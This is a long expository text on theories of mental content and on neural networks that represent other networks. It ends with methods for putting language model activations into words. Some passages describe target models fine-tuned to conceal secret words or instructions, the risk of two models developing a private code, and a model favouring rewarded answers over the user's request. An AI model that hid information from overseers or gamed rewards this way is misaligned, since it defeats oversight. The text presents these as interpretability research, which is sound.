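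Dretske offers a test for distinguishing properties that always occur together in training. Water contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns to recognise water has also responded to oxygen every time, and we can find out which the child has learned to recognise by presenting rust or air. In the edge example, the same test shows that the record follows the activity. The record usually turns on if an experimenter stimulates the visual area when there is no edge, and usually stays off if the experimenter silences the area when there is one. But stimulating the retina in the right way would also make the child respond as if to water. The test can separate two properties of an object, but if we use it to choose between the object and a stage on the path from it, it always selects the one nearer to the response.

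### Content from what the reader needs

Ruth Millikan's solution is to look at a sign's consumer, the system that responds to it, rather than its producer. Vervet monkeys run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. According to the chapter *Teleosemantics*, each call's truth condition is the circumstance in which the consumers' response would help them survive. The first call is therefore about leopards, the second about eagles and the third about snakes. A call can be false, because monkeys can run into the trees when there is no leopard.

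On Millikan's view, a sign doesn't have to be about its cause. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide the bacteria away from oxygen-rich water, which is poisonous to them. The lecture notes *PHL471* explain that magnetic north causes the magnets to point as they do, but the bacteria need the direction to lead away from oxygen. On this view, the magnets therefore represent the direction away from oxygen.

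By the same reasoning, the content of the edge record depends on how the system uses it. If an animal lifts its foot whenever the record is on, the step succeeds only when there is an edge, so the record is about the edge. In 18% of cases the record is wrong even though it matches the activity, and in 2% it is right by luck, since it doesn't match the activity. If the system instead uses the record to turn down the visual area when that area is active, perhaps to save energy, this succeeds only when the record matches the activity, so the record is about the activity. It is then right in the 18% of cases and wrong in the 2%.

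Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, develops a related theory that doesn't require identifying a consumer. Brains have many layers, branches and feedback loops, so it is often impossible to say which single system consumes a given state. He begins with task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised. A state's content comes from whichever of its correlations best explains how the system achieves those outcomes through its internal processing.

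He proposes a test that provides evidence for this, though it doesn't define content. We ask which correlation would most increase the chance of success if strengthened and most reduce it if weakened. For the animal lifting its foot, success means that the record matches the edge, which happens 74% of the time. If the record's match with the edge rises by 10 percentage points, so does the success rate, to 84%. If the record's match with the activity rises by 10 points, to 100%, the success rate rises only to 80%, so the test favours the edge. When the record's job is to turn down the activity, the success rate is 90%. Improving the activity's match with the edge from 80% to 90% would raise the record's match with the edge to 82% but leave the success rate unchanged, so in this case the test favours the activity.

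The test does not always settle what a unit represents. Shea applies it to ALCOVE, a neural network that in his example sorts objects into two boxes, A and B. Each unit in its hidden layer responds to one particular object. The test does not settle whether such a unit represents the object or the object's category, because mistaking one A object for another still leads to the right box. He concludes that it represents the object, because this better explains how the network gets from visual features to a category. So even when everyone agrees about the task, the choice may depend on which explanation is best.

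### When a record is about both, or about another state

One state can have two contents if different systems use it for different purposes. Shea gives the example of a chicken that calls when it sees a predator. To other chickens the call means that a predator is nearby, and to the predator it means that the chicken has seen it and could easily escape. Something similar happens in the worm *C. elegans*, which has a reflex that steadies it when it feels pressure at the front. The motor signal that drives the worm forward also cancels this reflex, so the signal is a command to move for one system and can be a report of the coming movement for another. If the edge record both guided the animal's steps and turned down the visual area, it could be true for one purpose and false for the other at the same time.

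A brain signal can also plausibly be about another representation. Shea (2012) argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* that this is true of reward prediction errors, which are brain signals that reflect the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received. In the model behind his argument, the brain stores an estimate of the reward that an action will bring, and according to *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, the signal indicates that this estimate is inaccurate. For example, if an animal expects five drops of juice and gets three, the error is −2 and the estimate should fall. Whether the correction succeeds depends on how wrong the estimate was, which is a reason, on a theory based on use, to say that the signal is about the estimate. Alternatively, the signal may evaluate and adjust the system without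 representing anything.

This case shows that a record can be about internal activity without being part of any sophisticated self-knowledge. It also shows that, to support the claim that a summary in the brain is about the activity it summarises, we would need evidence that the summary has good effects when it matches the activity and bad effects when it doesn't. The same kind of evidence matters for theories of consciousness in which one brain state can misdescribe another.

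Theories based on use still don't clearly determine exactly how a content should be described. When a frog snaps at a passing fly, the state that triggers its tongue might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists several decades of attempts to solve this problem and says that some of the most important objections still lack a satisfactory answer. Martinez's review of Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) describes a rival version that focuses on the producer of a representation rather than its consumer. That may help with the frog, but the edge example would remain ambiguous, because the function of the reader that produces the record could be to respond to the activity or to respond to edges by means of the activity.

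### Content from relations

Many theories hold that a system's functions depend on its history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating, by chance, an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate would behave like the original, but these theories have the odd result that its brain states would lack functions, because they have no history of evolution or learning. According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that these states would have no settled content at first, but would acquire it as the duplicate interacted with its surroundings and learned. People who think the duplicate would see a red square straight away must hold that content depends on its present organisation.

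Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, looks for such content in the relations between a system's states. A computer file can be read in several ways, like Lerchner's sequence of voltages, but a brain state that constitutes seeing a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. He defines the ambiguity of a representation R as

Ambiguity = H(I|R),

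where I is its interpretation and H is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If a file could equally well be in any of four formats, its ambiguity is 2 bits. If only one interpretation is possible, it is zero.

His experiments used small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron per digit. He shuffled the ten output neurons of a trained network and asked whether he could tell which neuron stood for which digit from their relations alone. For each pair of neurons, he measured how similar their incoming connections were. He then averaged these similarities over five reference networks whose neurons had known labels, and searched all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's neurons for the one whose similarities were closest to the average.

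The result depended on the training method. Some networks used dropout, which switches off random hidden neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

| Training | Neurons identified by matching | Neurons identified by a trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| With dropout | 100% | 75% |
| Standard | 38% | 25% |
| None | 12% | 10% |

Random guessing would identify 10%. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so ambiguity can vary with little change in performance. The matching also worked well between networks with hidden layers of different sizes. In a second experiment, a decoder used the relations between input neurons to estimate the distance of each neuron's pixel from the centre of the image. It explained 84% of the variation in distance in standard networks and about 70% in dropout networks. This distance doesn't determine a pixel's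 position, because many pixels lie equally far from the centre.

Lässig anticipates the objection that the matching procedure is itself an outside interpreter, and replies that it finds a structure in the networks rather than imposing one. That is a fair reply about the structure, but the labels come from the reference networks. The procedure shows that a neuron occupies the same place in one network as the neuron labelled "3" does in others, but someone first had to know what the neurons in those other networks responded to.

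His zero ambiguity is also relative to a context. He measures H(I|R,C), where C includes facts such as the kind of network and the set of possible answers. With those fixed, a neuron had to stand for one of ten digits, so "a 3 in the image" and "hidden activity typical of a 3" were not competing answers. He argues that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context too. In his tests, a decoder could tell from the relations between a dropout network's neurons, with 99.8% accuracy, whether the network had learned digits or items of clothing. But this test only distinguished between two sets of images, and a better decoder of the same kind would not necessarily distinguish an image from the activity it causes.

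The edge record is an especially hard case for a theory of this kind. When Lässig used only two output neurons, matching did no better than guessing, because the similarity between two things is the same in both directions. The record has two values, and the only relation between them is that they differ. Relations alone don't determine which value means "edge", let alone whether the record is about the edge or the activity. If the four interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is the full 2 bits.

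A richer record might help answer the first question. If it had many values for edges of different lengths and contrasts, the similarities among those values might reveal which value stood for which kind of edge. But the activity must also preserve those similarities to be useful to vision. The more faithfully it does so, the less we can use them to tell whether the record is about edges or activity. Landau and Keren similarly argue that when studies find that different AI models organise information in similar ways, the similarity doesn't show what a state represents or distinguish a correct representation from an error.

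Here is how each theory judges the cases where the two readings of the record disagree:

| Theory | Matches only the activity (18%) | Matches only the edge (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske's definition of information | No information about either | No information about either |
| Dretske's answer to error, if the system learned the record as a sign of edges | Wrong | Right |
| Millikan or Shea, if the record guides steps | Wrong | Right |
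| Millikan or Shea, if it regulates the activity | Right | Wrong |
| Relations alone | No verdict | No verdict |

The percentages are the same in every row, so more precise measurements of them would not help us choose a row. Of these theories, those based on use handle this example best, because they explain why the same record could be about either subject and identify what evidence would decide between them. However, they don't determine what a record is about if it has no task or if the system has only just come into existence.

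### How specific the content is

Coarse-graining does limit how precise the content can be. If the third tone in the gear device is about the car's speed, its content is that the speed is between 25 and 49 miles per hour, not that it is 43. The tone is the same for all speeds in that range, so it can't represent the difference between them.

This also affects how often the record is wrong. Suppose the speedometer always reads 3 miles per hour too high. Its reading is wrong at almost every speed, but the tone is wrong at only nine of the 100 speeds, the three just below each boundary. At 47, for instance, the pointer shows 50 and the fourth tone sounds instead of the third. At 43 the pointer shows 46, and the third tone is true of both the car and the pointer. A coarser record is right more often, and its possible subjects disagree less often, but only because it is less specific about each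 of them.

The grouping doesn't supply the standard of correctness either. Dretske chose the four ranges because they are roughly the speeds at which a driver should use each gear. If a mechanic fits a new gearbox that needs third gear only from 30 miles per hour, the device will still group the speeds as before and sound the third tone at 27. That tone is correct if it means that the speed is between 25 and 49, but wrong if it means that the driver should be in third gear.

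## Training one network to summarise another

If any transformation of a representation counts as a representation of it, an engineer would not need to build a separate network to represent another network's activity. Each layer of an ordinary network transforms the activity of the layer before it, so every layer after the first would already be higher-order. Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, warn that a higher-order theory of consciousness based on this definition would lead to a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is nearly everywhere.

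Kanai, Takatsuki and Fujisawa (2025), in *Meta-representations as representations of processes*, put the problem in terms of functions. One network computes y = f(x) from an input x, and another computes z = g(y). Since z = g(f(x)), z is also just a transformation of the input. For example, if x is an image and y marks its edges, z might mark its corners. Corners are features of the image, so we don't need to suppose that z is also about y.

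Moving g into a separate network does not change this equation, so researchers have tried changing what the second network receives and what it learns to do.

### Knowledge in a network and knowledge for it

In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on two family trees, one Italian and one English. Given "Maria" and "wife", for instance, it had to output "Roberto". Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked nationality, but some hidden units came to respond to it. The network used this information to name relatives and could not use it for anything else, such as sorting the people by country.

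Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali (2007), in *Consciousness and metarepresentation*, say that such knowledge is *in* the network but not *for* it, a distinction they take from Clark and Karmiloff-Smith. To be for the network, knowledge would have to be available to it apart from the task that produced that knowledge. This requirement is stricter than the condition of use, which Hinton's network already meets. To meet the stricter requirement, they used a second network that reads the first one's hidden units but is outside its causal chain, meaning that it plays no part in producing the first network's answers.

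In their first simulation, a network with 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units learned to recognise the ten digits. A second network received the activity of the 5 hidden units and had to reproduce the activity of all 35 units in the first. Cleeremans and his co-authors measured each network's error as a share of its error before training. The first network's error fell faster at first, but after 50 to 100 passes through the digits the second network's error was lower. They concluded that the hidden activity had become stable enough for another network to learn from while the first network was still making many mistakes. The comparison is loose because the two networks had different tasks and 5 of the second network's 35 outputs only had to copy its inputs. The second network's task was also the reverse of summarising, since it had to produce 35 values from 5.

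Their second simulation did require a summary. The first network had 7 inputs, one for each segment of a digit on a digital watch, and 100 hidden units. The second network took the activity of those hidden units as input and produced a high or low bet. The researchers trained it to bet high when the first network had identified the digit correctly and low otherwise, so it had to sort every pattern of activity across the 100 units into two groups.

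At first the second network mostly bet low, and later it mostly bet high. Its bets were at chance level after about 40 passes, when the first network was right half the time. A network that ignored individual cases would do much the same. Always betting low succeeds 80% of the time if the first network is right 20% of the time, and always betting high succeeds 90% of the time if it is right 90% of the time. Either policy succeeds only half the time if the first network is right half the time. So at that stage the second network had probably learned how often the first one was right, but not which of its answers were right.

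### Betting on another network's answers

Three years later, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans gave the second network better information in *Know thyself* (2010). They modelled experiments in which people make a decision and then bet on whether it was right. Someone who decides well but bets badly seems to know something without being aware of knowing it.

In two of the three simulations, the first network learned to reproduce its input as its output. A comparator then subtracted each output from the matching input. For example, an input of (1, 0) and an output of (0.9, 0.2) give differences of 0.1 and −0.2. The second network used a weighted sum of these differences to choose between a high and a low bet. The bet therefore depends on what the first network does with the input, since damage that changes its output for the same input also changes the differences. This kind of comparator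 works only when the input contains the right answer.

The first simulation modelled a patient with blindsight, who can locate some stimuli that he is not aware of seeing. The researchers trained 15 networks to locate stimuli and to bet on their answers, then added noise to the input patterns to imitate faint stimuli. A bet is good if it is high after a right answer or low after a wrong one. The two middle columns below are calculated from the percentages that Pasquali and colleagues report.

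| | Right answers | High bets after right answers | High bets after wrong answers | Good bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, faint stimuli | 74% | 16% | 23% | 32% |
| Networks, noisy patterns | 78.5% | 37% | 9% | 48.5% |
| Patient, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Networks, clear patterns | 80% | 63% | 23% | 66% |

Pasquali and his co-authors describe the match as close because both the patient and the networks answered well but bet poorly when the stimuli were faint. However, the middle columns show that the patient's bets on faint stimuli did not separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas the networks bet high four times as often after right answers. The networks' odds of betting high were about six times greater after a right answer than after a wrong one, with or without noise. The noisy networks made fewer good bets because they bet low too often, even though the second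 network still had information about which answers were right.

The second simulation tested whether betting could carry over to new material. In the original experiment, people memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. Before the networks saw any such strings, the researchers trained the second network to bet on how well the first one reproduced random patterns. They then reset the first network and froze the second, so the second could not learn which strings to bet high on.

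After brief training on the strings, the first network was right 72% of the time and 56% of the bets were good. The second network bet high after 51% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so it had some ability to judge answers to a task it had never practised. With longer training, the first network was right 98% of the time but only 65% of the bets were good, whereas always betting high would have made 98% of them good.

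The third simulation used a gambling task in which the first network chose a card from one of four decks. The input did not contain the right answer, so there was no comparator. The second network took the first one's hidden units as input and learned from whether each card won. Pasquali and his co-authors say that the second network's knowledge stayed in the system but was not available to the system, because the second network did not represent the first one's accuracy. A theory of content based on use supports a similar conclusion. The second network's bet succeeded when the card won, so it may have been about the card. In the simulation with strings, the bet succeeded when the first network was right, which is a reason to say that it was about the first network.

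### Summarising how a network works

A bet reports only whether an answer is likely to be right. Many networks already provide this through softmax, a standard formula that turns their output scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A softmax function converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three possible answers into probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the highest probability can serve as a measure of confidence. Kanai and Fujisawa object that if this measure counted as a higher-order representation, most networks used in computer vision would have one.

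Kanai and colleagues therefore propose that a higher-order representation should represent the process f that turns x into y, rather than the state y or its reliability. They build on Cleeremans (2011), who describes the conscious mind as the brain's implicit theory about itself. Their proposal also resembles the comparator, which receives both the input and output of the first network.

To test the idea, the researchers trained thousands of small networks to compress either images or sounds. Each network reduced patches of 16 × 16 values, taken from greyscale pictures or from charts of sound frequencies over time, from 256 numbers to 16. A 256 × 16 matrix of weights therefore specified the whole compression. There were 41 datasets, each for one kind of object or sound, such as aeroplanes or air conditioners. The researchers trained 600 networks on each dataset, then used 500 of them to train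 the next stage and kept 100 for testing.

The second system was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It took the first networks' weights as input. It reduced each of the 16 columns of a matrix to 3 numbers, then reduced the resulting 48 numbers to 16. The researchers trained it on networks from 20 datasets, half of them visual. A simple classifier then labelled each test network according to the most similar training networks.

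| Question about a test network | With the autoencoder | From the raw weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did it learn from images or sounds? | 100% correct | About 50% |
| Which dataset did it learn from? | 25.4% | 7.85% |

The first result covered all 4,100 test networks, including those from the 21 datasets absent from the autoencoder's training. The second covered only the 20 datasets included in that training. Guessing among the ten datasets of the right kind would be correct 10% of the time.

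The comparison with raw weights probably exaggerates the autoencoder's advantage. The order of a network's 16 columns makes no difference to what it can do, so two networks that learned the same features can have very different raw weights if their columns are in different orders. The researchers sorted the columns before the final stage of compression but gave the raw-weight classifier unsorted columns. A classifier that used simple, order-independent features of the weights would have been a stronger baseline.

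The bigger limitation is that the autoencoder takes no activity as input. Kanai and his co-authors designed it this way to separate the effect of the process from the effect of particular inputs. But this means the 16 numbers are the same whether the network is processing an aeroplane, random noise or nothing at all. They summarise what the network is disposed to do, and cannot be wrong about what it is doing now. It is also unclear whether they are about the network. Its weights reflect the data it learned from, so the numbers could equally be about the difference between pictures and sounds. Only the researchers' classifier uses the numbers, and no task depends on which of the two they are about.

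Kanai and his co-authors acknowledge that distant brain areas cannot access one another's connection strengths. They suggest that an area could instead receive both the input and the output of another area and learn how the two signals are related. Their experiment shows that a process can have a compact description that distinguishes vision from hearing, but it does not show that a system could form this description of its own parts.

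### Networks with a model of their own attention

Another line of research gives a network a record of its own attention. It comes from attention schema theory, according to which the brain uses a simplified model of its attention to help control that attention. The theory also includes a claim about experience, but the network experiments test only what such a model is useful for.

In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, Wilterson and Graziano (2021) trained an agent to follow and catch a falling ball on a grid full of random black squares. The agent could move an attention window that removed the noise inside it. A second grid, its attention schema, always showed it where the window was. The agent learned less well when the researchers removed the schema before training. An agent can therefore benefit from a record of its attention that its designers supply and keep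 accurate, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would develop one itself.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, cut the link between the second grid and the window. The second grid now contained a square that the agent could move freely. They gave the agent up to 4 points for keeping the window on the ball and up to 2 points for catching the ball.

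| Agent | Tracking | Catching |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to move the square itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| Square always showed the window's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Second grid removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Square moved at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Trained without the second grid | −0.39 | −0.84 |

Moving the square at random is a fairer control than removing the grid, because the agent had never operated without one. Each change severely reduced the agent's performance, so the agent was using the square.

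The agent had learned to use the square to give itself a rough hint about the window's position, and this worked as well as an exact record. When the researchers trained another network to locate the window's centre among 64 positions, it was right 61% of the time from the square alone, compared with 40% when the square moved at random. It was right 60% of the time from the noisy image alone and 81% from the image and the square together. The hint helped most at intermediate levels of noise. When every square outside the window was black, for example, the agent could easily find the window. But Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent for each level of noise.

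These results do not establish that the square represented attention. The tracking score implies that the ball was inside the window on about 97% of steps, so a square that followed the ball would also indicate where the window was. The same problem arises in deciding whether a record represents an edge or the activity the edge causes. An experimenter could push the window away from the ball during a trial and check which one the square's later movements matched.

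Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, asked whether modelling its own attention helps a network deal with other agents. Liu and colleagues had reported in 2023 that groups of networks coordinated better when they learned to predict their own attention. Farrell's team adapted that design, which uses the kind of attention found in modern chatbots, where numerical scores determine how much each part of an image affects the processing of the others.

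In one study, researchers trained networks to classify images, and also trained some of them to predict their own attention scores. A "receiver" network then had to tell a "sender" network's real attention scores from shuffled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| | Sender has a schema | Sender has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver has a schema | 80.9% | 54.6% |
| Receiver has no schema | 70.6% | 52.8% |

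The receiver's schema helped, but the sender's mattered much more. As a control, the researchers checked whether networks with a schema were also better at classifying images or at switching to a new set of images. They found no significant difference, which suggests that a schema does not make a network better at everything merely by making it more complex. However, the tests were unlikely to detect a small difference.

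The control also does not rule out filtering as a source of the benefit. Networks with a schema had an extra filter that set some attention scores to zero, and the receiver was given the filtered scores. Shuffling may be easier to detect in these scores, whether or not the sender has learned to predict itself. Testing networks with the filter but no training in self-prediction would show how much of the benefit comes from the prediction.

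In a further experiment, pairs of networks coloured in a picture together. They earned points for colouring new pixels and lost points when both chose the same pixel. The average reward was 2.04 when both networks had a schema, 1.91 when one did and 1.76 when neither did. In mixed pairs, the network without a schema gradually coloured more pixels while its partner coloured fewer. Farrell and colleagues infer that the partner with the schema had become easier to predict.

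### Networks that predict their own activity

One possible reason is that a network trained to predict itself becomes simpler. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to classify digits, photographs or film reviews while also predicting the activity of some of their own hidden units. The training minimised

L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σᵢ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²,

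where L_c is the classification error, aᵢ is the activity of hidden unit i, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and n is the number of predicted units. The weights w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. A network can reduce the second term by improving its predictions, but also by changing its activity so that it is easier to predict.

The researchers measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the final layer, since weights near zero have little effect, and by the real log canonical threshold, an estimate of how many parameters a network effectively uses. Both were lower in networks that predicted themselves, and giving self-prediction more importance usually lowered them further. The researchers removed the outputs that made the predictions before comparing the networks, so the difference did not come from measuring extra outputs. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell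 slightly, but it improved a little on film reviews.

In the extreme case, a network whose hidden units never changed would be perfectly predictable but useless for classification. The classification task normally prevents this, but when Premakumar and colleagues weighted self-prediction 20 or 50 times as heavily as in their lowest setting, their smaller digit networks failed to learn the digits properly.

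It is less clear that self-prediction caused the simplification. The comparison networks had no second task, so a different prediction task of the same size might have had a similar effect. The final layer of the digit networks received the same hidden activity it had to predict, so it could in principle have succeeded by copying that activity. A self-model of this kind need not be a summary, because it can have as many values as the activity it describes.

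### Three ways the design can fail

A second network may relearn the first network's task. If the first network often misreads the digit 4 and the second also has access to the image, the second could learn to bet low whenever the image shows a 4, without using the first network's activity. To detect this, a researcher could show both networks a 7 but replace the first network's activity with its activity on a misread 4. The second network's bet should fall if it uses that activity, but will stay high if it uses only the image.

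The second network may also track nothing beyond the first network's confidence. *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax* (2026) comes from a project on predictive coding networks, which adjust their activity over several steps to reduce errors in their own predictions. The initial hypothesis was that these steps would reveal more about a network's accuracy than a single pass could. But the internal values moved by only around 0.0001 on average over 13 steps, so the networks behaved almost as if they had made a single pass, and the method for reading their accuracy reduced to softmax. A summary of confidence can still be about the first network, and it can be wrong, but its content is only that an answer is probably right. Researchers can test whether a second network adds anything more by checking whether its bets still separate right answers from wrong ones among answers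 with the same softmax confidence.

The third possibility is that nothing uses the summary. *Engineering Sentience* (Demin, Webb and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which several second networks each read one layer of a first network and output a single number, the probability that the layer represents the world correctly. It suggests several ways to train these networks, such as checking a sound against what the system sees. In its example, the rest of the system would choose the interpretation i that maximises fᵢ(S)E(S), where fᵢ(S) is the support that a signal S gives to that interpretation and E(S) is the signal's reliability. But if E(S) is the same positive number for every interpretation, it cannot change which one the system chooses. If two interpretations have support of 0.5 and 0.3, the system chooses the first whether the reliability is 0.9 or 0.2. Reliability would matter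 if the system weighed the signal against another source of information, a case the paper also describes. The paper presents a design, not an experiment, and notes that designers could choose a different formula.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) directly tested the use of a self-model. His system disables or replaces parts of itself, records how its performance changes and trains the self-model to predict the effects of changes it has not tried. Like the autoencoder that reads weights, the self-model describes how the network is organised rather than its activity at a given moment. For instance, two parts may be redundant, so that removing either does little harm but removing both does a lot. In an artificial system whose structure was known to Tomaszewski but not to the learner, raising the number of tested pairs from 4 to 56 cut the average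 prediction error from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The self-model identified redundant parts well, but did not reliably identify parts that work only in combination.

One control shuffled which recorded effect went with which change. The error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 for the correct pairing, so the self-model had learned what particular changes do and not just how large their effects tend to be. Its predictions are also about the network, since they are false whenever a change to it has a different effect from the one predicted.

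For the test of use, Tomaszewski gave two versions of the system the same self-model. One version used the self-model's predictions to choose how to reorganise the network, and the other chose at random. Using the predictions reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by about 32%. But this was not a statistically significant improvement over a simpler method that relied directly on the recorded results of earlier changes. In a larger image-classification network, Tomaszewski also found that using the self-model had no advantage in robustness over directly trying out the same number of repairs.

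## Putting a language model's activity into words

A network that bets on another network's answers produces a single bit, whose meaning researchers choose in advance. A language model can instead learn to describe another model's activity in sentences. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer assigns every token a long list of numbers, called its activations. The describing model reads these activations and writes a sentence such as "The assistant will speak like a pirate." An enormous number of different lists could fit that sentence, so the sentence is the describing model's summary of the activations.

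Each question put to such a reader defines a different coarse-graining. "Is the tone formal?" divides activations into those that get the answer "yes" and those that get "no", and "Is the text in French?" divides the same activations differently.

### Training a reader to answer questions

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced the method in *LatentQA*. They give the model they want to describe (the target) an instruction followed by an ordinary question. For example, they tell it to be a pirate and ask what colour the sky is. They record its activations at a middle layer. Another language model writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then insert the activations into a copy of the target, add one of these questions and train the copy to produce the answer.

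A reader could succeed by copying the instruction's words from the activations at those words. To prevent this, Pan and his co-authors sometimes supply only the activations for the question about the sky. These activations still contain some information about the instruction, because a language model uses earlier tokens when it processes later ones.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Pan and colleagues trained the reader on 16,732 examples and tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one test, Llama 3 was given a hidden instruction to impersonate a famous person. Using only the activations for the user's messages, the reader identified the person 100% of the time from a varied list of 25 and 92% of the time from a list of 25 scientists. It beat GPT-4, which was given the whole conversation except the hidden instruction, by 2.7 and 18.7 percentage points. But Llama 3's input contained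 the person's name, so the reader may only have recovered text from that input.

In another test, the reader received activations from a phrase that mentioned, for example, a country, and had to name that country's currency. It averaged 70% over six tasks of this kind. Linear probes averaged 38%, and Patchscopes, an earlier method that inserts activations into a model without training it to read them, averaged 32%.

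Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a much wider range of tasks. Their oracles learned from about a million examples. About 64,000 came from the LatentQA conversations, and 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. The other 600,000 asked the oracle to predict the tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it received. To insert a vector v where the oracle's own activation is h, they compute

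h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the method shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so activations from different sources arrive at a comparable strength.

They tested the oracles on targets that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, to learn new facts or to hide something.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Comparison |
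|---|---|---|
| A secret word that the target hints at but never says | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations |
| A secret instruction that the target received in code | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that uses activations |
| The subject on which the target learned to give bad advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 for an earlier method |
| Facts about an invented person, given only the name | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained copy |

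The last row covers three openly available models. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracle may not be the only cause of low scores on this task. The target models answered open questions about the invented people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not encode the facts reliably. Karvonen and his co-authors also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and rarely express uncertainty.

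*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies problems with both the LatentQA conversations and the token-prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, text the target itself produced, and a stronger insertion.

### Rebuilding the activations from the description

Training on questions requires known answers, which limits it to properties that researchers can create or label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this restriction by using two copies of the target. The first turns an activation h into a description, and the second tries to turn the description back into h. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation, ĥ, close to the original. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

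FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation and E denotes an average over many texts. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 100 from h̄, and the rebuilt ones miss by an average of 30, the FVE is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Each description has fewer than 500 tokens, so it must leave out detail. The first copy's word choice is also partly random, so one activation can produce several descriptions. Strictly speaking, the method therefore produces a noisy record rather than a fixed coarse-graining.

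The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and his co-authors reduced this risk by first training both copies on summaries that another model wrote. They then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

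The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the activity described affected the target model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it would rhyme this with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description. They converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the target's activity at the end of the first line. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked cleanly only about half the time.

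This edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear through Anthropic's public service.

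### Known answers or reconstruction

If researchers ask a trained reader whether a model represents its user as Russian, the reader can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. Fraser-Taliente and his co-authors therefore give more weight to claims that appear without prompting. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and descriptions of its activity mentioned Russian long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but not the replies. They also trained their own question-answering readers and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%.

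Training by reconstruction takes more computation than training an oracle. For Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of reconstruction training took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours. Karvonen and his co-authors needed about 90 hours on slightly newer processors to train an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Reconstruction also doesn't prevent false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente et al. found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

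In their models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting what a model would do but also added more unsupported details. Chen argues that the reward is too limited because it depends only on the best single guess at the activation. Suppose an activation is one number. One description fits activations that are equally likely to be −1 or 1. Another fits activations that are 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise equally likely to be −2 or 2. In both cases the best guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so both descriptions earn the same reward. Chen's alternative rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that fit it, and this slowed the growth of unsupported details in three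 families of models.

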